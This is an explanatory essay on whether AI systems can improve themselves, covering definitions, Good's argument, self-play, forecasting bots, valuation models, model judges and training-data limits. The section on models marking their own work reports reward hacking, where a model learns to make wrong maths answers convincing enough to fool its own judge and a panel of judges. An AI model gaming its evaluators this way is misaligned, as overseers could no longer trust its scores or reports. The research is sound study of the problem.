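# Whether AI systems can improve themselves, and how the process would work in practice

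## What self-improvement means and what the process has to do

An AI system improves itself when its own work makes it, or the model that replaces it, more capable. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the classic statement of the idea, which for decades was discussed only by philosophers and a small number of computer scientists. It is now an engineering matter. AI companies use their current models to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next ones, and investors back firms that exist to automate AI research. One of these firms, Recursive Superintelligence, raised 650 million dollars in May 2026, according to *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, a report in the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun.

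Whether AI systems can improve themselves depends on what "self-improvement" means. People use the term for things that happen every working day at AI companies and for others that, as far as anyone knows, have never happened.

### The parts of a system and how a company makes one

A present-day AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model puts out for a given input. Training sets the weights using text and exercises, known as training data. The file does nothing by itself. Chips do the arithmetic, both during training and each time someone uses the model. A scaffold, an ordinary program around the model, gives it instructions, memory and tools such as a terminal or a web browser. A programmer can rewrite a scaffold in an afternoon, but producing new weights for a leading model takes months and a data centre.

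A company building a model that writes code starts with pretraining, in which a program runs through an enormous quantity of text, much of it code, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts each next piece of text well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts exercises, something scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Code suits this method because a computer can score it by running tests, without a person marking it. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits reinforcement learning on checkable answers with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025. The company then tests what the model can do and what it does wrong, and finally deploys it by putting the weights on servers and giving people access.

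The model could improve something at each of these stages. In pretraining, it could rewrite the training program to finish sooner on the same chips. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives every new model a small version of this task, in which it must make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as real training speed-ups, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

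During reinforcement learning, the code-writing model could write new exercises and the tests that grade them. During testing, it could look for weaknesses in its successor. After deployment, it could improve its own scaffold or review the code that runs the service. Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

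A better scaffold helps the current model within the hour, but faster training code helps only the next model.

### Which "self" improves

Salvaggio turns this into an objection by asking what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. How much a loop can do depends on where one draws the system's boundary and on what signal inside it replaces human judgement. He compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the echoes build up into noise.

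The complaint about the word is fair. People use it for at least three things.

The "self" that improves can be one running program, as when a code-writing model edits its scaffold and afterwards works better. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "self", but it is also where present systems are most limited, since a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had this limit in mind when he described recursive self-improvement as only just beginning, because current systems cannot keep learning.

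In a line of models, each model helps to train the next. Strictly speaking, no model here improves itself, because the older model stays unchanged and the company may well switch it off. OpenAI says that its GPT-5.6 Sol took part, with people involved, in the post-training (the training that follows pretraining) of a model named Luna. Luna belongs to a lower tier than Sol, so a large model was helping to train a smaller one, which is some way short of a model building its successor.

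The system that improves itself can be a company's people and models together. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The organisation got faster, with engineers still directing and reviewing the work.

A claim about AI self-improvement should specify which "self" it means. When a system rewrites its own scaffold or updates its own weights during use, the self is one running program. Claims about training data or the research behind a successor concern a line of models. Measurements of how much AI already speeds up AI development nearly always cover people and models together, so they provide little evidence of what the models could do alone. Claims about chips and power concern a still larger system that includes suppliers and factories.

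That settles the part of Salvaggio's objection about definitions. The rest, about which signal could substitute for human judgement, is a practical problem that no definition will solve.

### Four things that can come apart

*Self-improvement*, as defined at the start, is the weakest of four notions that writers tend to confuse. Suppose the code-writing model writes ten thousand exercises in COBOL, an old language that banks still use, and its successor learns COBOL from them. The model's own work has made its successor more capable. But skill at COBOL doesn't help train AI models, so the process stops there.

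*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement in which each gain also increases the ability to make the next one. If the exercises were about speeding up training programs instead, the successor would be better at the work that produced it. People may still choose the experiments, read the results and decide what to release. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that recursion can be partial in this way. They think it plausible that AI systems already contribute by creating or selecting better training data for later models, and they expect the effects to be largest if AI research becomes fully automated.

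*Full automation of research* means that AI does all the work of producing a successor, and no person has to propose, check or approve a step. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from automatability, which means that AI could make improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. A company might reach automatability and still employ researchers because of regulation or slow organisational change.

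*Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in people, chips or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model working without human help takes one month to find an improvement, which makes its successor 10 per cent more productive as a researcher. If each further improvement of that size takes 30 per cent more work than the one before, the second takes 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18 months, and the eleventh takes more than five. Progress slows even though the research is fully automated and each improvement helps produce the next. If each improvement takes only 5 per cent more work than the last, progress speeds up, and the eleventh takes about nineteen days.

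The top two of the four levels can be reached in either order. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the number of people to stay constant, but not to be zero. A company with a fixed staff of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips could meet the condition if its models multiplied the researchers' work quickly enough.

### What different writers call recursive self-improvement

Much of the public argument about recursive self-improvement goes wrong over what the term means. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risk from the most advanced models, surveyed the usage and found agreement only that a model's capabilities feed into the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, apply the term to any such feedback, and by that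 standard recursive self-improvement arrived years ago. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom wrote the METR note, decline to use the term in a technical sense and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead. Anthropic's definition concerns who does the work, while the economists' test concerns how fast the work goes. The slowing loop in the example above meets only Anthropic's definition, and the company with a fixed staff and ever faster progress meets only the economists' test. Anthropic considers something close to the second case more likely in the near future, with people setting directions and judging results while efficiency gains compound.

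Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but speaks for himself in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor, which to Ball's knowledge has never happened. He notes that human beings do not qualify, since nobody designs their children's brains to be superior to their own. METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. In response, Ball said he suspects that human researchers very often specified those tasks, following objectives that managers had set.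 He sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

That seems right as a description of who is in charge. But the word "weak" could be falsely reassuring about speed, since Ball says weak recursion might produce faster gains over the next year or so than any so far. His category also includes both a railway and a laboratory where people do little except pick goals, which are very different situations.

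### Good's argument, and the step that does not follow

Confusion between automating research and accelerating it goes back to the beginning. The idea had forerunners. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and Good described an early version of his own argument in 1959, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. The 1965 paper contains the paragraph that everyone quotes. Laid out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

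1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, with gains that neither shrink nor take longer and longer to find.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

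Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it even follows that the machine could design something better than itself. The problem is premise 4, which Good did not state and which nothing earlier in the argument supports. A better designer need not make faster progress if each further gain is harder to find. J. S. Hall similarly argues that even if people can build a machine that is their equal, and that machine can build another of the same level, it does not follow that either can improve itself without bound.

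Philosophers and economists have since tried to work out what premise 4 would have to be. David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design, which fixes the size of each step but not how long it takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said the open question is how much further intelligence comes from reinvesting thought, and he compared the process to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, the reaction dies away. Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile averaged 1.0006, and its reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky cautioned that minds differ from uranium and that nobody knows the corresponding number for AI. Growth that does take off may not last long. Genewein and colleagues note that friction in finite systems normally bends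 such growth into an S-curve, and that nobody knows where the bend would come in AI research.

Yudkowsky had earlier done more than anyone to popularise the phrase "recursive self-improvement". His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) described a "seed AI", which its programmers design from the start to understand and modify itself. He also distinguished weak from strong self-improvement, but he drew the line in a different place than Ball does. In Yudkowsky's weak form, the improver stays the same while the thing it works on grows, as when human culture accumulated while the brain changed little. Self-improvement is strong when the gains make the improver itself more intelligent. A laboratory where models help people train better models therefore counts as weak recursion under Ball's definition, but as already partly strong under Yudkowsky's.

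He expected human programmers to dominate the early stages of building his seed AI, and thought self-improvement would begin to matter only once the system was already fairly intelligent. That view has held up rather well. His picture of a mind whose programmers lay out its parts in code that it can read and rework has held up less well, because most of a present model's ability is in weights produced by training. Improving those weights takes data, experiments and a great many chips.

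### What the process has to do

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that the whole notion of AI generating ever better AI by itself is "nonsense", because a system would also have to enhance its own training and its hardware, and test the result exhaustively in the real world. One can doubt the conclusion and still take the demand seriously. Whether the gains compound, whether they have begun to, and how far people could drop out of the work all depend on how well AI systems can do the following:

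1. **Judge better than their teachers.** Tests can show that a program runs. They cannot show that a research direction deserves three months of a data centre's time, and a model that only copies human verdicts on such questions inherits human mistakes.
2. **Obtain training data.** The code-writing model has to learn from something, and the stock of good human-written code is finite.
3. **Change their own weights and code.** The possibilities run from small edits to a scaffold up to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help.
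4. **Do the research behind a successor.** This means choosing questions, designing experiments, and noticing when an approach has failed.
5. **Get chips, power and machines.** A better training method still has to run on hardware that somebody builds, pays for and plugs in.

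## How a machine can come to judge better than the people who taught it

Any method of improving a model keeps some of the model's outputs and discards the rest. A code-writing model can write a hundred versions of a program in the time a person takes to read one, and in reinforcement learning the scores those versions receive determine how the model changes. If people give the scores, the model may become faster and more consistent than its teachers, but it inherits their mistakes.

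A judge that rates answers, plans, outcomes or assets correctly on average may still be too weak for self-improvement, because selecting the highest-rated ones favors those it overrates. Suppose a judge rates one bad program in a hundred as excellent. Someone who submits a single program will probably never see this error, but a model that submits ten thousand bad programs will have about a hundred of them rated excellent, and training will then teach it to write more programs like those.

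How a machine could come to judge better than people depends on what its judgments can be checked against. The rules of a game, a proof checker or a set of software tests can provide an immediate check. A forecast, a house price estimate or a prediction about an experiment can be checked later against what happens. For taste and moral worth, there may be no standard beyond what people think, and then it isn't obvious what "better" would mean.

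### Games, proofs and tests

The clearest historical case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. It did not learn from human games. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* reports that the program played itself millions of times and within days could defeat the earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had already beaten the world's best players.

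The program contained a neural network that took in a board position and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure used these initial estimates to look ahead, trying promising moves and replies and spending most of its time on lines that kept turning out well. Suppose the network gives a move a 10 per cent probability because it appears to lose a stone. The search follows the line six moves further, finds that losing the stone wins a corner, and returns to the move so often that it makes up 60 per cent of the lines explored. Both figures come from the same network, but the 60 per cent is the better judgement because it rests on positions nearer the end of the game, where it is easier to tell who is winning.

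Training then moved the network's initial judgment of each position closer to what the search had found, and its estimate of the chance of winning closer to the actual result of the game. The next search started from better initial judgments and reached better conclusions than the last.

DeepMind tested the finished network with and without look-ahead search. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, it rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a network on human expert games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. Later in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero applied much the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

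An older technique called temporal-difference learning puts a similar idea into one line of arithmetic. The learner corrects each estimate slightly towards the estimate it makes one step later:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50 in one position and 0.70 in the position after the next move. With a step size of 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.50 + 0.1 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. If the same moves recur and the later estimate stays at 0.70, the earlier one rises to 0.538, then 0.554, and eventually gets close to 0.70.

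Here one guess corrects another, which sounds circular, and it would be if games never finished. But the last position has a real result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and repeated play carries that result backwards one position at a time until it reaches the opening. (AlphaGo Zero did without the intermediate guesses and trained its estimates directly on final results.)

This process uses no human opinions about good moves, so human skill did not limit it. But it needs exact rules, which let the program look ahead without acting in the world, and a result that nobody can dispute. Mathematics comes close, since a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Software tests, which can also filter model-written training data, are a weaker standard because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

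### Forecasts and events

Forecasts can be scored against events much as play can be scored against the results of games, though the outcome comes later and involves more luck. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance isn't necessarily wrong if it doesn't happen, so scoring rules average over many questions. A common one, the Brier score, penalises a forecast *p* by its squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster therefore does best in the long run by giving the true probability, even when their teachers believe something else. A model trained on enough resolved questions could in principle learn to forecast better than any person.

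It also has a way of practising that people lack. As Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains, developers can give a bot a snapshot of past data, wipe its memory, and run it on the same old questions as often as they like to see which changes help. (The bot must not have picked up the outcomes in its training, or the exercise is worthless.)

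On 5 September 2026 a bot became the first AI to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. AIs also took second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot for a couple of thousand dollars, in what he reckons was under 150 hours. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than 15 million dollars between them. The entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, though, and the contest covers only about four months.

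Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 round, four of the ten still scored higher than every individual bot.

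The most disputed claim came in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good forecasting records, and ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing comparison of AI systems with them. The paper reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The institute warned that it was extrapolating from human forecasts last collected in 2024.

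Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but some of its points are good. The people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and update theirs. Another concern is that models may copy market prices. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had access to the market price for each question, and its forecasts correlated 0.994 with those prices.

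Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, beat the market price they had been given by more than luck could explain across so many tests. So "parity" on market questions could mean that both sides stay close to that price. The Metaculus rounds use live professionals, so their human sample isn't stale, but they don't settle whether forecasters are copying the market price. The evidence seems to support rough equality on short-range questions, which is a large change from 2025.

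Whether the bots' gains will carry over to other kinds of judgement depends partly on how they made them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, argues that the bots' judgement in the ordinary sense is still worse than people's. But a bot can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. On his account it therefore needs less judgement, because it can base most of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis where a person has to go by feel.

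An AI research group mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as how much better a model will be if it is trained on particular data. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually.

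It is also unclear how far AI can surpass the best human forecasters, since part of the future may be chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will far surpass top humans rather than level off near them.

### House prices, and what happens when somebody acts on them

Property valuation has a longer record. An automated valuation model estimates a home's price from recorded sales and from features such as floor area and location. An appraiser picks a few comparable sales and adjusts their prices for differences from the home being valued. The buyer and seller have normally agreed on a price before the appraisal, and the appraiser usually knows it.

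Knowing the contract price biases appraisals considerably. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, by Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, used repeat appraisals to show that appraisers who knew the contract price valued homes 4.2 to 8.3 per cent higher than appraisers who didn't, and were more than twice as likely to arrive at the contract price or above. Eriksen notes in a related paper that, for at least two decades, appraisers have valued homes at or above the purchase price in over ninety per cent of the transactions that the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac finance. *Opportunities to Improve the Value of Appraisals* (Palim and Rosenblatt, 2016) suggested considering whether to stop giving appraisers the price.

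A program that never receives the contract price can't be biased towards it. Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHFA Working Paper Touts Benefit Of Automated Valuation Models* (2018) summarises research at the US housing finance regulator on loans from 2012 to 2016. The research suggested that automated valuations may be less biased and more accurate than appraisals, especially in rural areas. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, quoted by the valuation firm Collateral Analytics, found that automated estimates predicted mortgage default better than appraisals did.

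This doesn't make the program better for every purpose. *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages* (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020) describes the choice between the two as a trade-off between noise and bias. Suppose, for illustration, that appraisals run 5 per cent too high on average and scatter by 3 per cent around that, while the program is right on average but scatters by 7 per cent. On a single home, the appraiser's typical error is √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 per cent, which is smaller than the program's 7 per cent. Averaged over a thousand homes, the program's errors largely cancel out, but the appraiser's 5 per cent bias remains.

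Even that advantage can disappear when somebody trades on the estimates. The American property website Zillow, which publishes automated home valuations, also bought homes to resell. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. Zillow (2021) wrote down its stock of homes by about 304 million dollars because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them, and forecast another 240 to 265 million dollars in losses for the next quarter. The home-buying business lost more than 380 million dollars in the third quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Zillow closed it and announced that it would cut 25% of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company anticipated.

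Zillow had to predict what a home would sell for months later in a turbulent market, which is harder than estimating its value today. A buyer who relies on estimates can also lose money even when the estimates are unbiased. If a hundred homes are each worth 300,000 dollars, and a program estimates half at 330,000 and half at 270,000, its average estimate is exactly right. But if the buyer offers those amounts, the owners of the undervalued homes refuse and the owners of the overvalued homes accept. The buyer ends up with fifty homes and has overpaid by 30,000 dollars on each. It is hard to say how much this effect added to Zillow's losses.

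A system that picks its successor by taking the candidate its judge rates highest will tend to pick a model that the judge has overrated.

### Pooling judges

Combining judges is the simplest way to get a verdict better than any of them could give alone. Take five who are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

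10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

A model that learned to reproduce the majority verdict would be right 84 per cent of the time, more often than any of its teachers. Majority voting lowers accuracy, however, when the judges are worse than a coin toss. If five judges are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right only 32 per cent of the time.

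The panel's advantage over a single judge depends mostly on its members making independent mistakes. Suppose the five share a blind spot that makes all of them wrong on one question in five, and on the rest each is right 87.5 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority is now right about 79 per cent of the time, and even a thousand such judges could not exceed 80 per cent. If the five copy one another, the panel is only as accurate as one judge.

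In forecasting contests, the best systems often combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer. But adding members indiscriminately makes the forecasts worse. Wilson found that the ten best bots together finished 0.26 points behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 finished about 12 points behind. Language models from different companies are also trained on much of the same internet text, so they probably share many mistakes.

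### Models that mark their own work

When no test or later event can show whether an answer is good, a company can have a model judge it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a single model write several answers to each instruction and score them out of five against a written rubric, then trained it on pairs of its own better and worse answers. They reported that over three rounds the model improved both at following instructions and at scoring. However, their main evidence for better answers came from a benchmark that uses another language model as the judge.

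Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a loop of this kind on grade-school maths. A small Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou made it answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. After training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, but the share that was correct according to the researcher's answer key stayed at about 20 per cent.

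This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The model was wrong about as often as before, but its wrong answers had become more persuasive. A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers before training and 89 per cent after. The wrong answers it accepted were now shorter and neatly laid out, but the arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly and changed nothing else, the inflation did not appear.

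The gap between how often the judge accepts a model's answers and how often they are right can never exceed the share that are wrong, so it must be small for a model that is nearly always right. When the model could reason before answering, it got about 84 per cent right and the gap was 9 points instead of 74. This is reassuring for easy work, but self-improvement has to happen on problems that the model mostly gets wrong, where the gap can be largest.

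Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem. Zhou accepted an answer only if judges from three model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) all approved it, but they still passed 65 per cent of wrong answers on average over three runs. In the run with the lowest rate, 55 per cent, all three judges accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Training against the panel made the problem worse because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. A fourth judge not used in the training also accepted more of the model's errors than before.

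The method that worked was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was marking. With the candidate answer still in view, the same model went from accepting 72 per cent of wrong answers to accepting about 1 per cent. It could already solve these problems, but seeing an answer biased its verdict towards that answer, much as the contract price biases the appraiser's valuation. Palim and Rosenblatt's suggestion for appraisers is close to Zhou's remedy for models.

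The remedy has two limits. First, the judge must be able to solve the problem itself. On a coding task, the smallest judge did worse when it had to commit to a solution first, because its own solutions were mostly wrong. Second, when Zhou used the repaired judge as the training reward, the inflation went away because the model no longer got better at fooling the judge, but its accuracy at maths stayed about the same. The experiments used small models and mostly school arithmetic, and the inflation appeared in only three of the five runs that included a Gemma model, so the exact numbers may not hold for the largest systems.

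### Judges that improve too

If a judge never changes, a model has unlimited time to find the judge's weak spots. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the judges change as well. The system searches through many versions of the scaffolds around a model, some of which produce code, papers or proofs while others review them. For a stretch of the search, one reviewer stays the same and grades everything, while the system tests rival reviewers on work that already has a verdict, such as code changes and papers that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the stretch, a rival takes over only if it has done better on that test. If one takes over, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer.

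This limits how much quality can drop when one reviewer replaces another. If the test measures each reviewer to within 3 points of its true quality, the new reviewer can be at most 6 points worse than the old one, and normally it will be better.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the resulting coding system passed 82.1 per cent of tasks that were not used in the search, against 75.0 per cent for a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Software tests marked the tasks, so this result doesn't depend on any model's opinion. The results on writing are harder to interpret. Reviewers accepted 40.5 per cent of the system's scientific papers, against 21.8 per cent for the fixed-evaluator version, but all four reviewers were AI systems, one of them a product of the same search. On Olympiad proofs, the system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for a prover that people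 had designed by hand. That lead disappears when the system's own grader is removed from the panel, with scores of 4.03 and 4.08 respectively.

Iacob and colleagues also found a bias that a self-improving system could easily exploit. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still matched 80 per cent of the human verdicts. Similar rates are the right target only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody checked.

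AI reviewers of papers are checked against past human decisions. A reviewer with a perfect score would agree with the human reviewers every time, including when they were wrong. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of supervision may limit how good evaluators can become, and they hope that added pressures, such as the one against AI-written papers, can push evaluators past that limit. Determining whether a reviewer had passed it would require knowing what makes a paper good, independently of what reviewers think of it.

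### Taste and moral worth

Nobody can check a poem's quality with a test suite or wait for an event that will settle how people ought to treat animals. Whether a machine could judge such things better than people depends on what makes a judgment about them correct, and philosophers disagree about that.

Suppose first that people can discover values by reflection. Then there is some verdict they would reach if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think, heard the best arguments and resolved their own contradictions. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the state in which someone has adjusted their general principles and particular verdicts until they fit together. On this view, people's present opinions are evidence about the right answer but can be mistaken, like an early estimate of who is winning a game. A machine would judge better than people if its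 verdicts were closer than their present ones to those they would reach after such reflection.

An AI system could even use something like AlphaGo Zero's method. It would start with a first impression, work through the consequences and counterexamples, compare the result with its judgments of similar cases, and then train itself so that its first impressions move closer to the conclusions it reached. But reflection, unlike a game of Go, has no definite end that settles the result. Two people who start from different convictions may think carefully for years and end up further apart, and the order in which they hear the arguments may determine what each concludes.

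One partial check would be to have the model predict what a group of people will conclude after a long, well-informed discussion, and then to hold the discussion. This turns part of the question into a forecast that can be checked against the outcome. It works only if the model stays out of the discussion, because otherwise the model could make its prediction come true by supplying persuasive arguments. That would repeat Zhou's result with people as the judges.

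If human judgement is itself the standard, so that a joke is funny whenever people find it funny, then no machine can judge better than people taken together, because there is no further fact for them to get wrong. A machine can still judge better than any one person. A single reader's verdict on a novel reflects mood, haste and private associations as well as the novel, so a model trained on thousands of readers' verdicts could predict the general verdict more reliably than most critics, and at best perfectly. Somebody also has to decide whose verdict counts, the experts' or the public's, and this year's or the next generation's. If people read mostly what models write, their taste may shift towards it, and the models' scores would then rise with no change in the models.

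The two views have different implications when most people reject a machine's verdict. If values can be discovered by reflection, the verdict could still be right, so it makes sense to examine the machine's reasons. If human judgement is the standard, settled and widespread rejection shows that the verdict is wrong.

AI companies can leave much of this disagreement unresolved. Experiments eventually test even research taste, the ability to choose which questions are worth pursuing. But while a company can measure whether a new model writes faster code, how often the model should refuse a request or tell users something they don't want to hear depends on what people value. A model that makes these choices for its successor needs a standard that tests can't provide.

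## Where the training data would come from

A judge can only select from existing material, and a model needs a lot of it. People wrote most of what today's models were trained on. To surpass those people, a model has to get the rest of its data from its own filtered answers, problems it generates for itself, records of its work with tools, or the physical practice of robots.

### How much human text there is

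Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of a word in English. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how many tokens of public human text exist, and their current figures date from 2024. They used Google's index, which holds roughly 250 billion pages, as a stand-in for the searchable web. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, the index contains some 440 trillion tokens. After they allowed for the uncertainty in each number, their central estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach, might hold 3,100 trillion.

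Villalobos and colleagues think that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making a model much worse. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they count as worth up to five times as much text. These two corrections roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a fortyfold gap would close in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected the largest training runs to use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median.

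Developers can still make progress after that date by learning to get more out of each token or by using material from other fields. For self-improvement, gaps in the text may matter more than its quantity. Programmers publish the program that worked and seldom the versions that failed, so the code-writing model trains on many finished solutions and few examples of somebody recovering from a mistake. The web also has no worked solutions to problems that nobody has solved.

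### Generate, check, retrain

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, worked out the basic method for turning a model's own answers into training data. They started with a language model of six billion weights, thousands of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples that showed how to reason in steps. Their cycle runs like this:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
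2. A program compares each answer with the known one and discards the attempts that got it wrong.
3. For each question it missed, the model receives the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. Training adjusts a fresh copy of the original model on everything the program has kept.
5. The new model attempts the questions again, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop rising.

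The third step provides hints because a failed attempt leaves nothing to train on. Without them, the cycle ends once the model stops solving questions it hadn't solved before.

On a test of everyday knowledge, with questions such as where you put your grapes just before checking out, the model scored 36.6 per cent when it only saw the worked examples and 60.0 per cent after training on the answers without any reasoning. With STaR it scored 72.5 per cent, about the same as a model thirty times its size. On sums of up to five digits, it scored 89.5 per cent after sixteen rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3 per cent for a version trained without written reasoning.

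Researchers have since varied almost every step. *AdaSTaR* (2025) notes that some start each round of training from the original model, as Zelikman and colleagues did, while others continue from the latest one. According to *EpiCaR* (2026), this kind of training also often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right.

STaR's filter checked each final answer against a known one but did not check the reasoning. The everyday-knowledge questions offered five options, so bad reasoning would reach the right answer about a fifth of the time by luck. Even a small rate of lucky passes can add a lot of bad reasoning to the training data on hard problems, because wrong attempts far outnumber right ones.

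Suppose 10 per cent of the code-writing model's answers to some difficult exercises are right, and its verifier accepts 90 per cent of right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and the verifier accepts 90 of them. If it also accepts 5 per cent of the 900 wrong answers, that adds 45, and 67 per cent of the kept data is right, up from 10 per cent before filtering. But if it accepts 30 per cent of the wrong answers, that adds 270, and only 25 per cent of the kept data is right.

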